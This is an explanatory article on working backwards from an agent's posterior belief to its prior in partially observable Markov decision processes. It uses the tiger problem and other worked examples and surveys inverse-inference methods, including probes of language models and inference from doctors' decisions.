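# Inferring an Agent's Prior Belief from Its Posterior

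## Belief updates and what it means to reverse one

An agent that cannot see the full state of its world has to act on a belief, which in decision theory means a probability distribution over the world's possible states. The agent revises this distribution after each action and each new observation, usually by Bayes' rule. The prior is the belief just before a revision and the posterior is the belief just after it, so one step's posterior is the next step's prior. To reverse an update, an analyst who knows the agent's posterior, and who knows or assumes how the agent revises its beliefs, works out what the agent could have believed before.

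The usual model of such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains "partially observable" with a frog jumping between lily pads. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the frog always knows which pad it is on. In the partially observable version, fog covers the pond, and the frog has to gather what hints it can about its position before it jumps.

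The model came out of operations research and control engineering. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit version, and *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) gave another early formulation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the techniques to planning problems in artificial intelligence and illustrated them with a small puzzle that later authors have reused.

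### The tiger problem

An agent stands in front of two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger, behind the other a large reward. The agent can open a door, or it can pay a small cost to listen first. Its hearing is imperfect: 85% of the time the noise seems to come from the side where the tiger is, and 15% of the time from the other side. Written as a POMDP, the puzzle has these parts:

| Part of the model | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
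|---|---|---|
| States | What might be true of the world | Tiger on the left, or tiger on the right |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Listen, open the left door, open the right door |
| Observations | What the agent can perceive | A noise on the left, or a noise on the right |
| Transition probabilities, T | How likely each next state is, given the present state and the action | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening either door starts the game again with the tiger behind a random door |
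| Observation probabilities, O | How likely each observation is, given the action and the state it led to | After listening, 0.85 for the correct side and 0.15 for the wrong one; after opening a door, 0.5 for each noise |
| Rewards | What each action is worth in each state | −1 for listening, +10 for the reward, −100 for the tiger |

The initial belief is the distribution the agent holds before it has acted or observed anything. Authors differ on whether it belongs to the model. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) lists it among the components of a POMDP, while Kaelbling and colleagues leave it out of their definition. Keeping it separate helps with backward reasoning, since it is often one of the unknowns.

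Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. Its new belief b′ in any state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

For each new state s′, the sum multiplies the old belief in every possible earlier state by the probability that the action led from there to s′, then adds the results. This gives the predicted belief, which is what the agent should expect after acting but before using the observation. Multiplying by O then shifts probability toward the states that made the observation likely. The divisor Pr(o | a, b) is the total probability the agent gave to the observation in advance. It is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

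Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side, listens, and hears a noise on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the predicted belief is still 0.5 for each side. Multiplying by the observation probabilities gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for the left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the right. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.85 and 0.15. If the agent listens again and hears another noise on the left, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief in "left" rises to 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97.

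The difference between 0.85 and 0.97 changes what the agent should do. At a belief of 0.5, opening a door at random is worth −45 on average, against −1 for listening. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that an agent with a single action left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Such an agent should therefore listen if it has heard one noise (0.85) and open a door if it has heard two (0.97).

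In the tiger problem, listening does not change the state of the world, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. Another example from the same paper shows the prediction step changing the belief. A robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. It can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three squares look alike. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put. It begins with a belief of one third in each ordinary square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 in the first square, 0.45 in the second and 0.45 in the fourth. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the figures are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. Much of this shift towards the fourth square comes from the movement, since the robot's view was the same both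 times and does not distinguish the ordinary squares.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, let the tiger move during the problem. In their noisy variant, something else may open a door between growls, each door with probability 0.1 per turn, which sends the tiger to a random side. An agent that was 0.85 confident the tiger was on the left therefore has a predicted belief of only 0.78 before the next growl. With the same hearing accuracy as before, a second growl on the left raises that belief to about 0.95 instead of 0.97, since the first growl may be out of date. Reversing this update requires undoing both the growl and the possible movement, and an analyst who forgets the movement will get the prior wrong.

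### What a belief keeps and what it drops

Oliehoek and colleagues define a belief as the probability of each state given the initial belief and everything the agent has done and observed since. The agent does not have to store that history, because it can compute its new belief from the last belief, the last action and the new observation. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the agent's decisions, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that bears on them, so an agent that acts on its belief can do as well as one that remembers every step. Striebel proved this for a wide class of control problems. Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 paper, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, shows that with a finite number of decisions left, the best payoff the agent can expect is a function of its current state probabilities.

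The tiger problem shows how much information the summary loses. A noise on the left is about 5.7 times (0.85 ÷ 0.15) as probable when the tiger is on the left as when it is on the right. This number is the observation's likelihood ratio. Each left noise multiplies the agent's odds on "left" by 5.7 and each right noise divides them by the same amount, so a left and a right cancel in either order. An agent that starts at 0.5 and hears left, right, left ends at 0.85, the same belief it would hold after a single left. From that starting belief, ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 sequences of noises but only eleven beliefs.

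In the version of the game that goes on indefinitely and counts later rewards somewhat less, Kaelbling and colleagues find that an agent starting from a belief of 0.5 should keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent only needs to track this difference. If its hearing is only 65% reliable, the required difference grows to five, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.96.

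Sufficiency concerns the present state of the world and the decisions still to come. A belief does not in general preserve the history that produced it, which limits what can be inferred by reasoning backwards. For example, a belief of 0.97 is compatible with an agent that began at 0.5 and heard two noises, and also with one that began at 0.85 and heard one. Opening a door loses even more information, because the tiger moves to a random side, the noise that follows carries no information, and the agent's belief returns to 0.5 whatever it was before.

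Sufficiency also requires the agent to have computed the belief properly, from correct transition and observation probabilities. A POMDP assumes the agent knows these probabilities. As Monahan points out, the decision maker knows every element of the model and learns only about the current state. Real agents may use a mistaken model. To reverse such an agent's update, an analyst needs the probabilities the agent used, even if they are wrong.

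### Three backward questions

"What came before this belief?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ even in the simplest example.

An analyst may want to know what the agent believed one step ago, which is the prior that went into the latest update. An analyst who knows the action and the observation can often recover this prior with some algebra. Another analyst may want the initial belief, which the agent held before any evidence arrived. This is harder to recover because it is further back. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that when observations are informative enough, the effect of a wrong starting belief fades exponentially, on average, as the steps go by. This helps an agent that started out wrong, but it also makes the starting belief harder to infer from later ones.

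The remaining question is what one should think, given everything known today, about the state of the world at the earlier time. Russell and Norvig (2002), in *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time*, call this smoothing, or hindsight, and distinguish it from filtering, the ordinary forward calculation of a current belief. Hindsight gives a better estimate of the earlier state than anyone had at the time, because more evidence has come in since. Their example is solving murders, where an investigator always needs hindsight to establish what happened at the scene. But evidence the investigator later finds about what happened is no guide to what a witness believed that evening, unless the witness had it too.

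In the tiger problem, the agent's prior belief and its smoothed belief differ after a single noise. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a noise on the left. Nothing it learns later can change the fact that its belief before listening was 0.5. The smoothed belief that the tiger was on the left before the agent listened is 0.85, because the tiger has not moved and the noise is therefore also evidence about its earlier position.

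The two quantities are related, which may be why they are easy to confuse. Russell and Norvig's formula for the smoothed belief multiplies the earlier belief in each state by the probability of all the later evidence given that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. An analyst who does not know the earlier belief and substitutes another distribution is doing what physicists and statisticians call retrodiction.

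An analyst can check for this confusion by putting the reconstructed prior through the update again. If the prior is correct, the result must be the original posterior. Starting from 0.5, one left noise gives 0.85, as it should. If the analyst mistakes the smoothed belief for the prior and starts from 0.85, the same noise gives 0.97 because the evidence is counted twice.

In the tiger problem, the smoothed belief equals the agent's present belief only because listening doesn't change the state. Russell and Norvig give an example where the state does change. A guard in an underground installation tries to judge the weather from whether the director arrives with an umbrella. Rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.7 and a dry day with probability 0.3, and the director carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The guard starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is raining on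 day 0. On day 1 the director brings an umbrella, and the guard's belief that it is raining that day becomes 0.818. The smoothed belief about day 0 depends on the probability of seeing an umbrella on day 1, which is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69 if day 0 was rainy and 0.41 if it was dry. Since the guard initially considered rain and dry weather equally likely, the belief that it rained on day 0 should now be 0.69 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.63, which differs from both the original 0.5 and the 0.818 for day 1. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) uses separate symbols for the predicted, filtered and smoothed distributions of a state.

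Hindsight may give a better estimate of the world, but an agent's old belief, though based on less evidence, can tell us more about the agent. Two agents may both be 97% sure the tiger is on the left and both open the right-hand door, even though one started with no opinion and heard two noises, while the other started 85% sure and heard one. Most of the first agent's confidence came from what it heard, while the second already had much of its confidence before it listened. Recovering the earlier belief separates what an agent brought to a situation from what it learned there. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide the description of an agent, which they call its type, into its belief and a "frame" that holds everything else: what it can do and perceive, how it takes the world to work, what it values and how it weighs rewards over time. A cautious agent and a confident one may therefore share a prior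 but differ in their rewards. Reversing a belief update recovers only the belief, and the analyst has to supply the transition and observation probabilities for the calculation from the frame.

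## Obtaining the posterior and a model of the agent

To reverse a belief update, an analyst needs the posterior, the transition and observation probabilities the agent used, and the agent's last action and observation. The engineer who built an agent may have all of these. Someone studying an animal, a doctor or a language model usually has to estimate at least one of them, and any error in the estimate carries over into the reconstructed prior.

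When only a few observations were possible, an analyst who doesn't know which one the agent received can still narrow the prior to a few candidates. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem is 0.85 sure that the tiger is on the left, and the analyst knows that it listened but not what it heard. Its prior was 0.5 if it heard a noise on the left and 0.97 if it heard one on the right. The analyst can handle a missing action the same way, by trying each possible action, and may be able to rule some out using the posterior. For example, opening a door always resets this agent's belief to 0.5, so an agent at 0.85 must have listened.

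The prior is harder to recover when the agent's model is unknown, because the agent could have assumed any probabilities. Using the true probabilities instead is risky. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 and wrongly believes that its hearing is 95% reliable. One noise on the left takes it to 0.95. An analyst who reverses this update with the true figure of 85% gets a prior of 0.77, and concludes that the agent suspected the left-hand door before it heard anything. Rerunning the update doesn't reveal the mistake, since 0.77 leads to 0.95 under the analyst's figures. To distinguish a lopsided prior from a biased update, the analyst needs either several posteriors or an independent estimate of the agent's model.

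If the posterior is missing, the analyst may be able to read it from the agent's memory, decode it from a neural network's activity, ask the agent for it, or infer it from the agent's behavior.

### Stored beliefs

Some planners store their belief as a list of numbers. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) proposes this design for agents built on large language models and tests it on the tiger problem and other tasks. A separate program holds the belief, updates it by Bayes' rule from probabilities that the designers supply, and passes only the result to the language model, which picks the action. Chattopadhayay and Halder withhold the log of past actions and observations from the language model because two logs can lead to the same belief but differ in length or order, and the model may respond differently to each.

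A stored belief can be read with few errors, but the program may have computed it incorrectly. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their own algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives a wrong posterior whenever the state can change. To recover the prior from that version's posterior, an analyst would have to reverse the faulty update that produced it. Large problems introduce a different error because planners usually approximate the belief with particles, a weighted sample of possible states. Any state without a particle gets a stored probability of zero, and reversing the update will not show how much probability it should have had.

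Many planners could also log every belief as they go. The previous belief is then on file and nobody needs to reconstruct it.

### Probes and stated probabilities

A trained neural network may encode something like a belief, but not in a labelled place. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity of interest from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict sequences generated by a process with hidden states. Using a linear map from the activations, they recovered a good approximation of the belief that an ideal observer would hold about the hidden state.

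Researchers train such a probe to match beliefs computed by applying Bayes' rule with the true probabilities. If the network works with mistaken probabilities, the probe may still learn to output the ideal observer's belief, because the activations contain enough information to work it out. The analyst would then run the update backwards from a belief the network never used. One test is to alter the activations along the direction the probe reads and see whether the network's behaviour changes as it would if its belief had changed. Probes also have ordinary fitting error, and an unconstrained linear probe can return negative probabilities.

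A simpler method is to ask for the posterior, since a language model will usually give a probability if the prompt requests one. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that large models are roughly calibrated on factual questions, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which they assign a probability of 80% are correct. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that this evidence concerns single questions, and that staying calibrated about a hidden state over many steps is a separate problem.

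Even a well-calibrated stated probability may not be the one behind the model's actions, because calibration only compares the stated number with the world. An agent that overestimates the accuracy of its hearing holds badly calibrated beliefs, so an accurate report of them would be badly calibrated too. The stated probability also depends on wording. The tiger agent should hold the same belief after hearing left, right, left as after hearing a single left. An analyst can give a language model both histories and compare its answers. A large gap would suggest that the model has no single belief to report.

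Rounding the posterior can also cause a larger error in the inferred prior. If an agent whose posterior is 0.97 reports 0.99, undoing the update from one left noise gives a prior of 0.95 instead of 0.85.

### Why one action leaves a range

Actions can be observed for almost any agent, including animals and people who cannot or will not state a probability. But an optimal policy takes the same action over a region of beliefs. With a single action left, the tiger agent opens the right-hand door if its belief in "left" is at least 0.90, opens the left-hand door if that belief is at most 0.10, and listens otherwise. Seeing it listen therefore shows only that its posterior is between 0.10 and 0.90.

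Observing the same action many times does not solve this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that recording how often each state holds when an agent takes a given action yields only an average of the beliefs that led to the action. Suppose an agent with accurate beliefs opens the right-hand door equally often when it assigns probability 0.97 and 0.99 to the tiger being on the left. The tiger will be on the left in 98% of those cases, although the agent never held a belief of 0.98.

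To do better, the analyst has to add information. The methods below use the agent's observations or the true state of the world, and assumptions about how the agent updates its beliefs and makes choices.

### Inverse rational control

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an agent acts well given its own beliefs and rewards but may be wrong about the world. They describe the agent with a subjective POMDP, which uses the transition and observation probabilities the agent assumes and the rewards it feels. The analyst knows the structure of the task and records the agent's observations and actions, but does not know the parameters of the subjective POMDP or the agent's beliefs at each moment.

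They estimate both with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a model when some of its variables are hidden:

1. Guess the numbers in the subjective POMDP.
2. Solve the planning problem for an agent that has those numbers. The solution gives the probability of each action at each belief. Wu and colleagues let the agent occasionally pick a worse action, which makes the action probabilities change smoothly as the numbers change.
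3. Using the recorded observations and actions, calculate how probable each sequence of beliefs is under the current guess. This is the expectation step.
4. Adjust the numbers so that the recorded actions, and the changes of belief between them, become more probable on average across those sequences. This is the maximisation step.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the fit no longer improves.

Step 3 would be trivial if the agent updated by exact Bayesian inference from a known starting belief, because the observations and the guessed numbers would determine every belief. Wu and colleagues instead divide beliefs into a limited number of bins and let them drift at random between neighbouring bins, because they think an animal is unlikely to distinguish 70% confidence from 80%. The output is therefore a distribution over the agent's belief at each time. The procedure can settle on a set of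 numbers that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Their test used a simulated forager and two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random in each box, and a coloured light gave an unreliable hint about whether food was there. The forager could wait, travel or press a button to open a box, and travelling and pressing carried penalties. Wu and colleagues gave the forager wrong assumptions. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the forager assumed 0.20 and 0.10.

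The procedure recovered parameters close to the forager's own from 5,000 time steps. The estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones, although Wu and colleagues show this in plots and do not quantify the error. When they simulated a second forager with the estimated parameters, it pressed, travelled and waited about as often as the original.

This agreement in behaviour does not show that the estimated beliefs are right, because errors in the estimated rewards can offset errors in the beliefs. Wu and colleagues note that in their estimates a higher penalty for pressing the button compensated for a mismatch in the assumed food rates. A forager that expects more food can behave much like one that expects less, if it also dislikes pressing more.

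### Interpole

Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. Their method, Interpole, estimates the agent's transition and observation probabilities and its initial belief. It assigns each action a point in the space of beliefs, and the agent is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest to its current belief. Another parameter sets how sharply the choice changes at the border between two actions' regions. The model has no rewards, so the analyst doesn't have to solve a planning problem.

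To fit the numbers, Interpole starts from a random guess and again alternates between two steps. It uses the recorded actions and observations to calculate how probable each sequence of hidden states is, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the fit. It repeats these steps until no further improvement is possible. The fit depends on how likely the agent's beliefs make its actions and on how likely the observations themselves are under these numbers. Fitting the observations pulls the estimates towards how the world really works, so evidence of any bias has to come from the actions.

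Hüyük and colleagues tested this on a simulated doctor who monitors a patient through imperfect tests and eventually declares the patient healthy or diseased. The task is close to the tiger problem, with tests in place of noises. In one version the doctor knows how accurate the tests are, and in the other the doctor believes they miss fewer cases of disease than they do.

They measured the error in the recovered beliefs by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, over each patient's visits. For the accurate doctor, Interpole's error was 0.0006, compared with 0.026 to 0.043 for three other methods that estimate beliefs. For the biased doctor, its error was 0.0038, compared with 0.083 to 0.085 for the other methods.

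The biased doctor shows where the difference comes from. This doctor tends to declare a patient healthy after two negative tests, when about 90% confident. One rival method, which estimated the tests' true accuracy and derived beliefs from it, reproduced the doctor's behaviour but put the confidence at about 70%. An analyst who used that estimate as the posterior would start the reversal from a belief the doctor never had. However, the simulated doctor is the kind of agent Interpole assumes, one that updates by Bayes' rule with wrong numbers.

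Hüyük and colleagues also applied Interpole to records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, who had visits every six months. The hidden states were normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia, and the action was whether to order an MRI scan. Nobody knows what these doctors believed, so the model can only be tested on how well it predicts their orders. Interpole's area under the ROC curve was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A black-box neural network scored 0.61. Neither score is high, and the doctors' beliefs could still have differed a lot from Interpole's estimates.

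From the estimated beliefs, Hüyük and colleagues conclude that 6.5% of patients seem to have been diagnosed late and that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. All nine clinicians they asked preferred the belief diagrams to a plain list of tests and results. This supports the claim that the diagrams are easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs in them are right. Hüyük and colleagues also say that Interpole does not identify a person's real intentions.

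### Separating overreaction from haste

Two agents can stop gathering evidence at the same moment with different beliefs. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) shows this with two simulated doctors. Their test is 70% accurate, and half the patients have the disease. A well-calibrated doctor waits for three positive results, which raise the probability of disease to 0.93. The two simulated doctors both tend to stop after two. One overreacts to the evidence, and the other interprets it correctly but requires less of it.

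Two positive results justify a belief of 0.84, which the hasty doctor would hold. A doctor who took the test to be 80% accurate would hold a belief of 0.94. Reversing the last update therefore requires knowing which doctor made the diagnosis.

Ordinary reward inference could not distinguish the two doctors. It assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate and attributes everything else to what the agent values. It estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a right one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second, with margins of error of about 0.3. The true ratio was 3.6 for both. Jarrett and colleagues instead fixed the rewards at their true value and estimated how far each doctor's model of the test departed from a neutral one and how readily each doctor's beliefs changed. With 1,000 simulated patient histories, these estimates distinguished the two doctors.

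The inference here depends heavily on the fixed rewards. Jarrett and colleagues point out that an analyst can draw no useful conclusions from behaviour without assuming something about the agent. In medicine, it may be reasonable to specify the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. For an unfamiliar agent whose goals are also in question, the analyst may have no similar basis for fixing the rewards.

### The inverse optimal filter

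Inverse rational control and Interpole both use the agent's observations. Often the analyst lacks these observations but knows the true state of the world. In Krishnamurthy's main example, a drone operator watches an enemy radar. The radar receives noisy signals of the drone's position, updates its belief and acts on it. The operator knows where the drone is and sees the radar's actions, perhaps imperfectly. A teacher who knows the material and sees only a student's exam answers has a similar problem.

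The inverse optimal filter produces a distribution over the agent's possible beliefs. Let w(b) be the weight that the analyst gives to the agent holding belief b. When the true state is s′ and the analyst sees action a, the new weight of each candidate belief b′ is

w′(b′) ∝ Pr(a | b′) × Σ_b w(b) × Σ_o O(o | s′)

where the last sum covers only the observations o that would take the agent from b to b′. In words, the analyst lists every belief the agent could have reached, weights each one by the chance that the true state produced the necessary observation, and weights it again by how well it explains the action. The sign ∝ means that the weights still need rescaling to add up to one.

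An agent in the tiger problem starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, and opens a door once it has heard two more noises on one side than on the other. The analyst knows that the tiger is on the left but cannot hear the noises. After the agent has listened twice, its belief in "left" is 0.97 with probability 0.72, 0.5 with probability 0.26, and 0.03 with probability 0.02. If it then opens the right-hand door, its belief must be 0.97. The analyst might instead rely on a camera that identifies the action correctly nine times in ten and reports each of the other two actions one time in twenty. If the camera reports that the right-hand door was opened, the probability that the agent's belief is 0.97 is 0.98.

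In this example an action identifies a single belief, although an action is normally consistent with a whole region of beliefs. The analyst knows the agent's initial belief, how it updates and how it chooses, so the agent could hold only a few beliefs. When the initial belief is unknown, the analyst has to put a distribution over it before starting the filter, and so has to assume part of what a backward analysis is meant to infer.

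The number of candidate beliefs can also grow exponentially. With ten possible observations, there may be a million candidates after six steps. This growth disappears when the state moves linearly, all the noise is normally distributed, and the agent uses a Kalman filter, the standard belief update for such problems. The analyst can then calculate the spread of the agent's belief in advance and needs only a second Kalman filter to track its mean. Krishnamurthy derives these results mathematically but reports no test of how accurately the filter recovers beliefs in practice.

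### Agents that forget

All the methods so far assume that an agent's last belief, last action and new observation determine its next belief. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) studies agents that violate this assumption because they remember past observations imperfectly and, at each step, recompute their beliefs from what they currently remember. If such an agent forgets an observation from ten steps ago, its belief changes as though it had never made that observation. An analyst cannot reverse this change by undoing the latest observation, because the change came from forgetting an older one.

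Their method tracks many hypotheses in parallel, each combining a possible rate of forgetting with many simulated versions of the agent's memory. At every step, the method lets each simulated memory decay, computes the resulting belief, and checks how likely an agent with that belief would have been to take the action the real agent took. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict the actions well.

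Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching object at the end of one of two corridors. At each step it loses each memory of the object with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate of this probability was 0.0087. They don't report a corresponding error for the agent's beliefs. Different rates of forgetting can be hard to tell apart at first. With a true rate of 0.4, the estimate fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.6 before it settled.

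These results depend on generous assumptions. The method is given the true rules of the maze and the correct form of the memory loss, and has to find only one number. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

### Priors from neural recordings

Takuya Isomura and colleagues have tried to recover priors from living neurons, without relying on behaviour. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology*, by Da Costa, Seth and colleagues, summarises this work. Their approach starts from the mathematical result that the activity of a broad class of simplified neural networks is equivalent to an approximate form of Bayesian updating in a POMDP. Each setting of a network corresponds to particular priors. For example, the threshold at which a neuron fires corresponds to a prior over hidden states. If real neurons resemble these networks,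 a researcher can fit a network to recorded activity and translate its thresholds into priors.

In 2023 Isomura and colleagues applied this to rat cortical neurons growing in a dish. They stimulated the cells, recorded the responses and estimated the corresponding POMDP. Da Costa and colleagues report that the fitted model accurately predicted the cells' later responses and how their connections changed as they learned. When the neurons' baseline excitability changed, the estimated priors changed as the theory predicts. A later study extended the approach to recordings from live zebrafish. Da Costa and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the recovered priors.

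Such figures would be hard to produce because there is no independent record of what a dish of neurons believes. Successful prediction supports the fitted model of the cells' activity, but interpreting one of the model's parameters as a prior also requires assuming that the cells perform this kind of inference. A purely mechanical description with the same equations would predict the recordings equally well.

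## Reversing one update when the action and observation are known

An analyst who knows the posterior and the agent's model, last action, and last observation can use ordinary algebra to look for the prior by undoing the two steps of the update in reverse order. The analyst first removes the effect of the observation from the posterior, which gives the predicted belief, and then removes the effect of the action, which gives the prior.

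### Undoing the observation

The analyst divides the posterior in each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results. Writing p(s′) for the predicted belief in state s′,

p(s′) = [b′(s′) ÷ O(o | s′, a)] ÷ K

where K is the sum of the bracketed term over all the states. For a tiger agent with a posterior of 0.85 after a noise on the left, the divisions give 0.85 ÷ 0.85 = 1 for the left and 0.15 ÷ 0.15 = 1 for the right. K is 2, so the predicted belief is 0.5 for each side. The calculation also shows how surprising the noise was, because 1 ÷ K is the probability the agent gave it in advance, here 0.5.

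With two states, the same step simply divides the posterior odds by the likelihood ratio to recover the odds before the observation. Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) traces the idea to Good, who applied it to an experiment on extrasensory perception. He worked out what prior beliefs an advocate or a sceptic would have to justify, given the result. Unlike Good, who could choose which posterior to examine, an analyst studying an agent has to use the posterior the agent holds.

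The division fails when the observation was impossible in some state. Suppose a tiger is behind one of three doors, and the agent looks behind the third and doesn't see it. The agent's posterior is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Its predicted belief could have been 0.6, 0.4 and 0, or 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, or any other split in which the first two doors keep the ratio of three to two and the third has a probability below 1, because the observation sets the third door to zero whatever its probability was before. Botero (1999) makes the same point about Bayes' theorem in *Sampling Weak Values*. If the evidence has zero probability over some range of possibilities, many different priors lead to the same posterior.

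Botero studied classical physical systems, in which motion is reversible and only reassessing the probabilities can destroy information. In a POMDP, the state transition caused by an action can destroy information too. If the observation was possible in every state, undoing its update always gives exactly one belief, so any remaining ambiguity about the prior comes from the transition.

Even when the answer is unique, this step can enlarge or shrink an error in the posterior. With two states, a small error is multiplied by p(1 − p) ÷ b′(1 − b′), where p is the predicted probability of one state and b′ is its posterior probability. Going from a posterior of 0.85 back to a prediction of 0.5 doubles the error, and going from 0.97 back to 0.85 multiplies it by more than four. The error shrinks if the observation went against what the agent expected. For example, a posterior of 0.5 after a left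 noise implies a prediction of 0.15, and the error halves.

This matters for agents that store approximate beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) works through the tiger problem with particles. It starts with equal numbers for each side, and after one growl the sample roughly represents a belief of 0.85. With twenty particles, 0.85 would mean seventeen on the left. Reversing the update with eighteen on the left would give a prior of 0.61 instead of 0.5, and with sixteen it would give 0.41.

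### Undoing the action

Each earlier state has a row of transition probabilities, which lists where the action could lead from that state and how likely each destination is. The predicted belief is a weighted average of these rows, and the weights are the prior. The analyst looks for weights that satisfy

Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) = p(s′) for every s′, with every b(s) ≥ 0 and Σₛ b(s) = 1

When the tiger agent listens, the row for "left" is (1, 0) and the row for "right" is (0, 1). The prior therefore equals the predicted belief, so a posterior of 0.85 after a left noise can only come from a prior of 0.5.

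When the agent opens a door, both rows are (0.5, 0.5), because the game places the tiger again at random. Every prior gives a predicted belief of 0.5, so every prior fits. In the version of the game in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016), opening a door also shows the agent exactly where the tiger was, but the reset removes this knowledge from the belief too.

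If there are as many later states as earlier ones and the transition table has an inverse, the analyst can multiply the predicted belief by that inverse. Rodriques (2014), in *Probability Theory without Bayes' Rule*, contrasts this with running Bayes' rule backwards, which requires a starting distribution over the earlier states. The inverse requires no such distribution, but it generally contains negative numbers and numbers above one, so the result may not be a probability distribution.

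### One prior, many or none

A predicted belief has at least one prior exactly when it lies in the convex hull of the rows, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This follows from the equations because a prior is a set of non-negative weights that add up to one.

There is at most one prior if the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the others. If two different priors gave the same predicted belief, then multiplying each state's row by the difference between the two priors at that state, and adding the results, would give zero everywhere. At least one difference is not zero, so its row would be a sum of multiples of the others, which contradicts independence.

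If the rows are dependent, there are numbers d(s), not all zero, such that multiplying each state's row by its d(s) and adding the results gives zero. Each row sums to one, so the numbers d(s) sum to zero. Adding a small multiple of d(s) to each state's prior probability therefore changes neither the prior's total nor the predicted belief. A prior that gives every state some probability can move along d in either direction until some state's probability reaches zero, and every prior along the way fits equally well. The consistent priors form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a line segment or a polygon, and choosing among them requires further assumptions.

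Even when the rows are dependent, a predicted belief at the edge of the hull can have only one possible prior. Suppose three earlier states have the rows (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A predicted belief of (1, 0) can come only from certainty about the first state, whereas (0.5, 0.5) could come from certainty about the middle state, an even split between the outer two, or many combinations of all three. *Estimation of quantum finite mixtures* (2009) gives the same conditions for recovering the weights of a statistical mixture, including the possible exceptions at the boundary, and credits Teicher with the classical result. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) cites a stronger 1968 version by Yakowitz and Spragins, which covers the case where the components are also unknown and the analyst knows only the family they come from.

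If the transition table has an inverse, the equations have exactly one solution, but that solution may not be a valid belief. Its entries always add up to one because each column of the inverse does, as *From Signed Networks to Group Graphs* (2025) shows, so the analyst has to check for negative entries. *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012) proves that the only transition tables whose inverses contain no negative numbers are permutations, in which every state moves with certainty and no two move to the same state. For any other invertible transition table, some predicted beliefs have no prior that could have produced them.

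*Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) extends this result to tables that have no inverse. A fixed table of ordinary probabilities can turn every predicted belief the agent could have reached into a prior consistent with it only if the rows at the corners of the hull share no destinations. In most noisy worlds no such table exists, so retrodiction, which produces a table of ordinary probabilities from a reference prior, cannot replace reversal.

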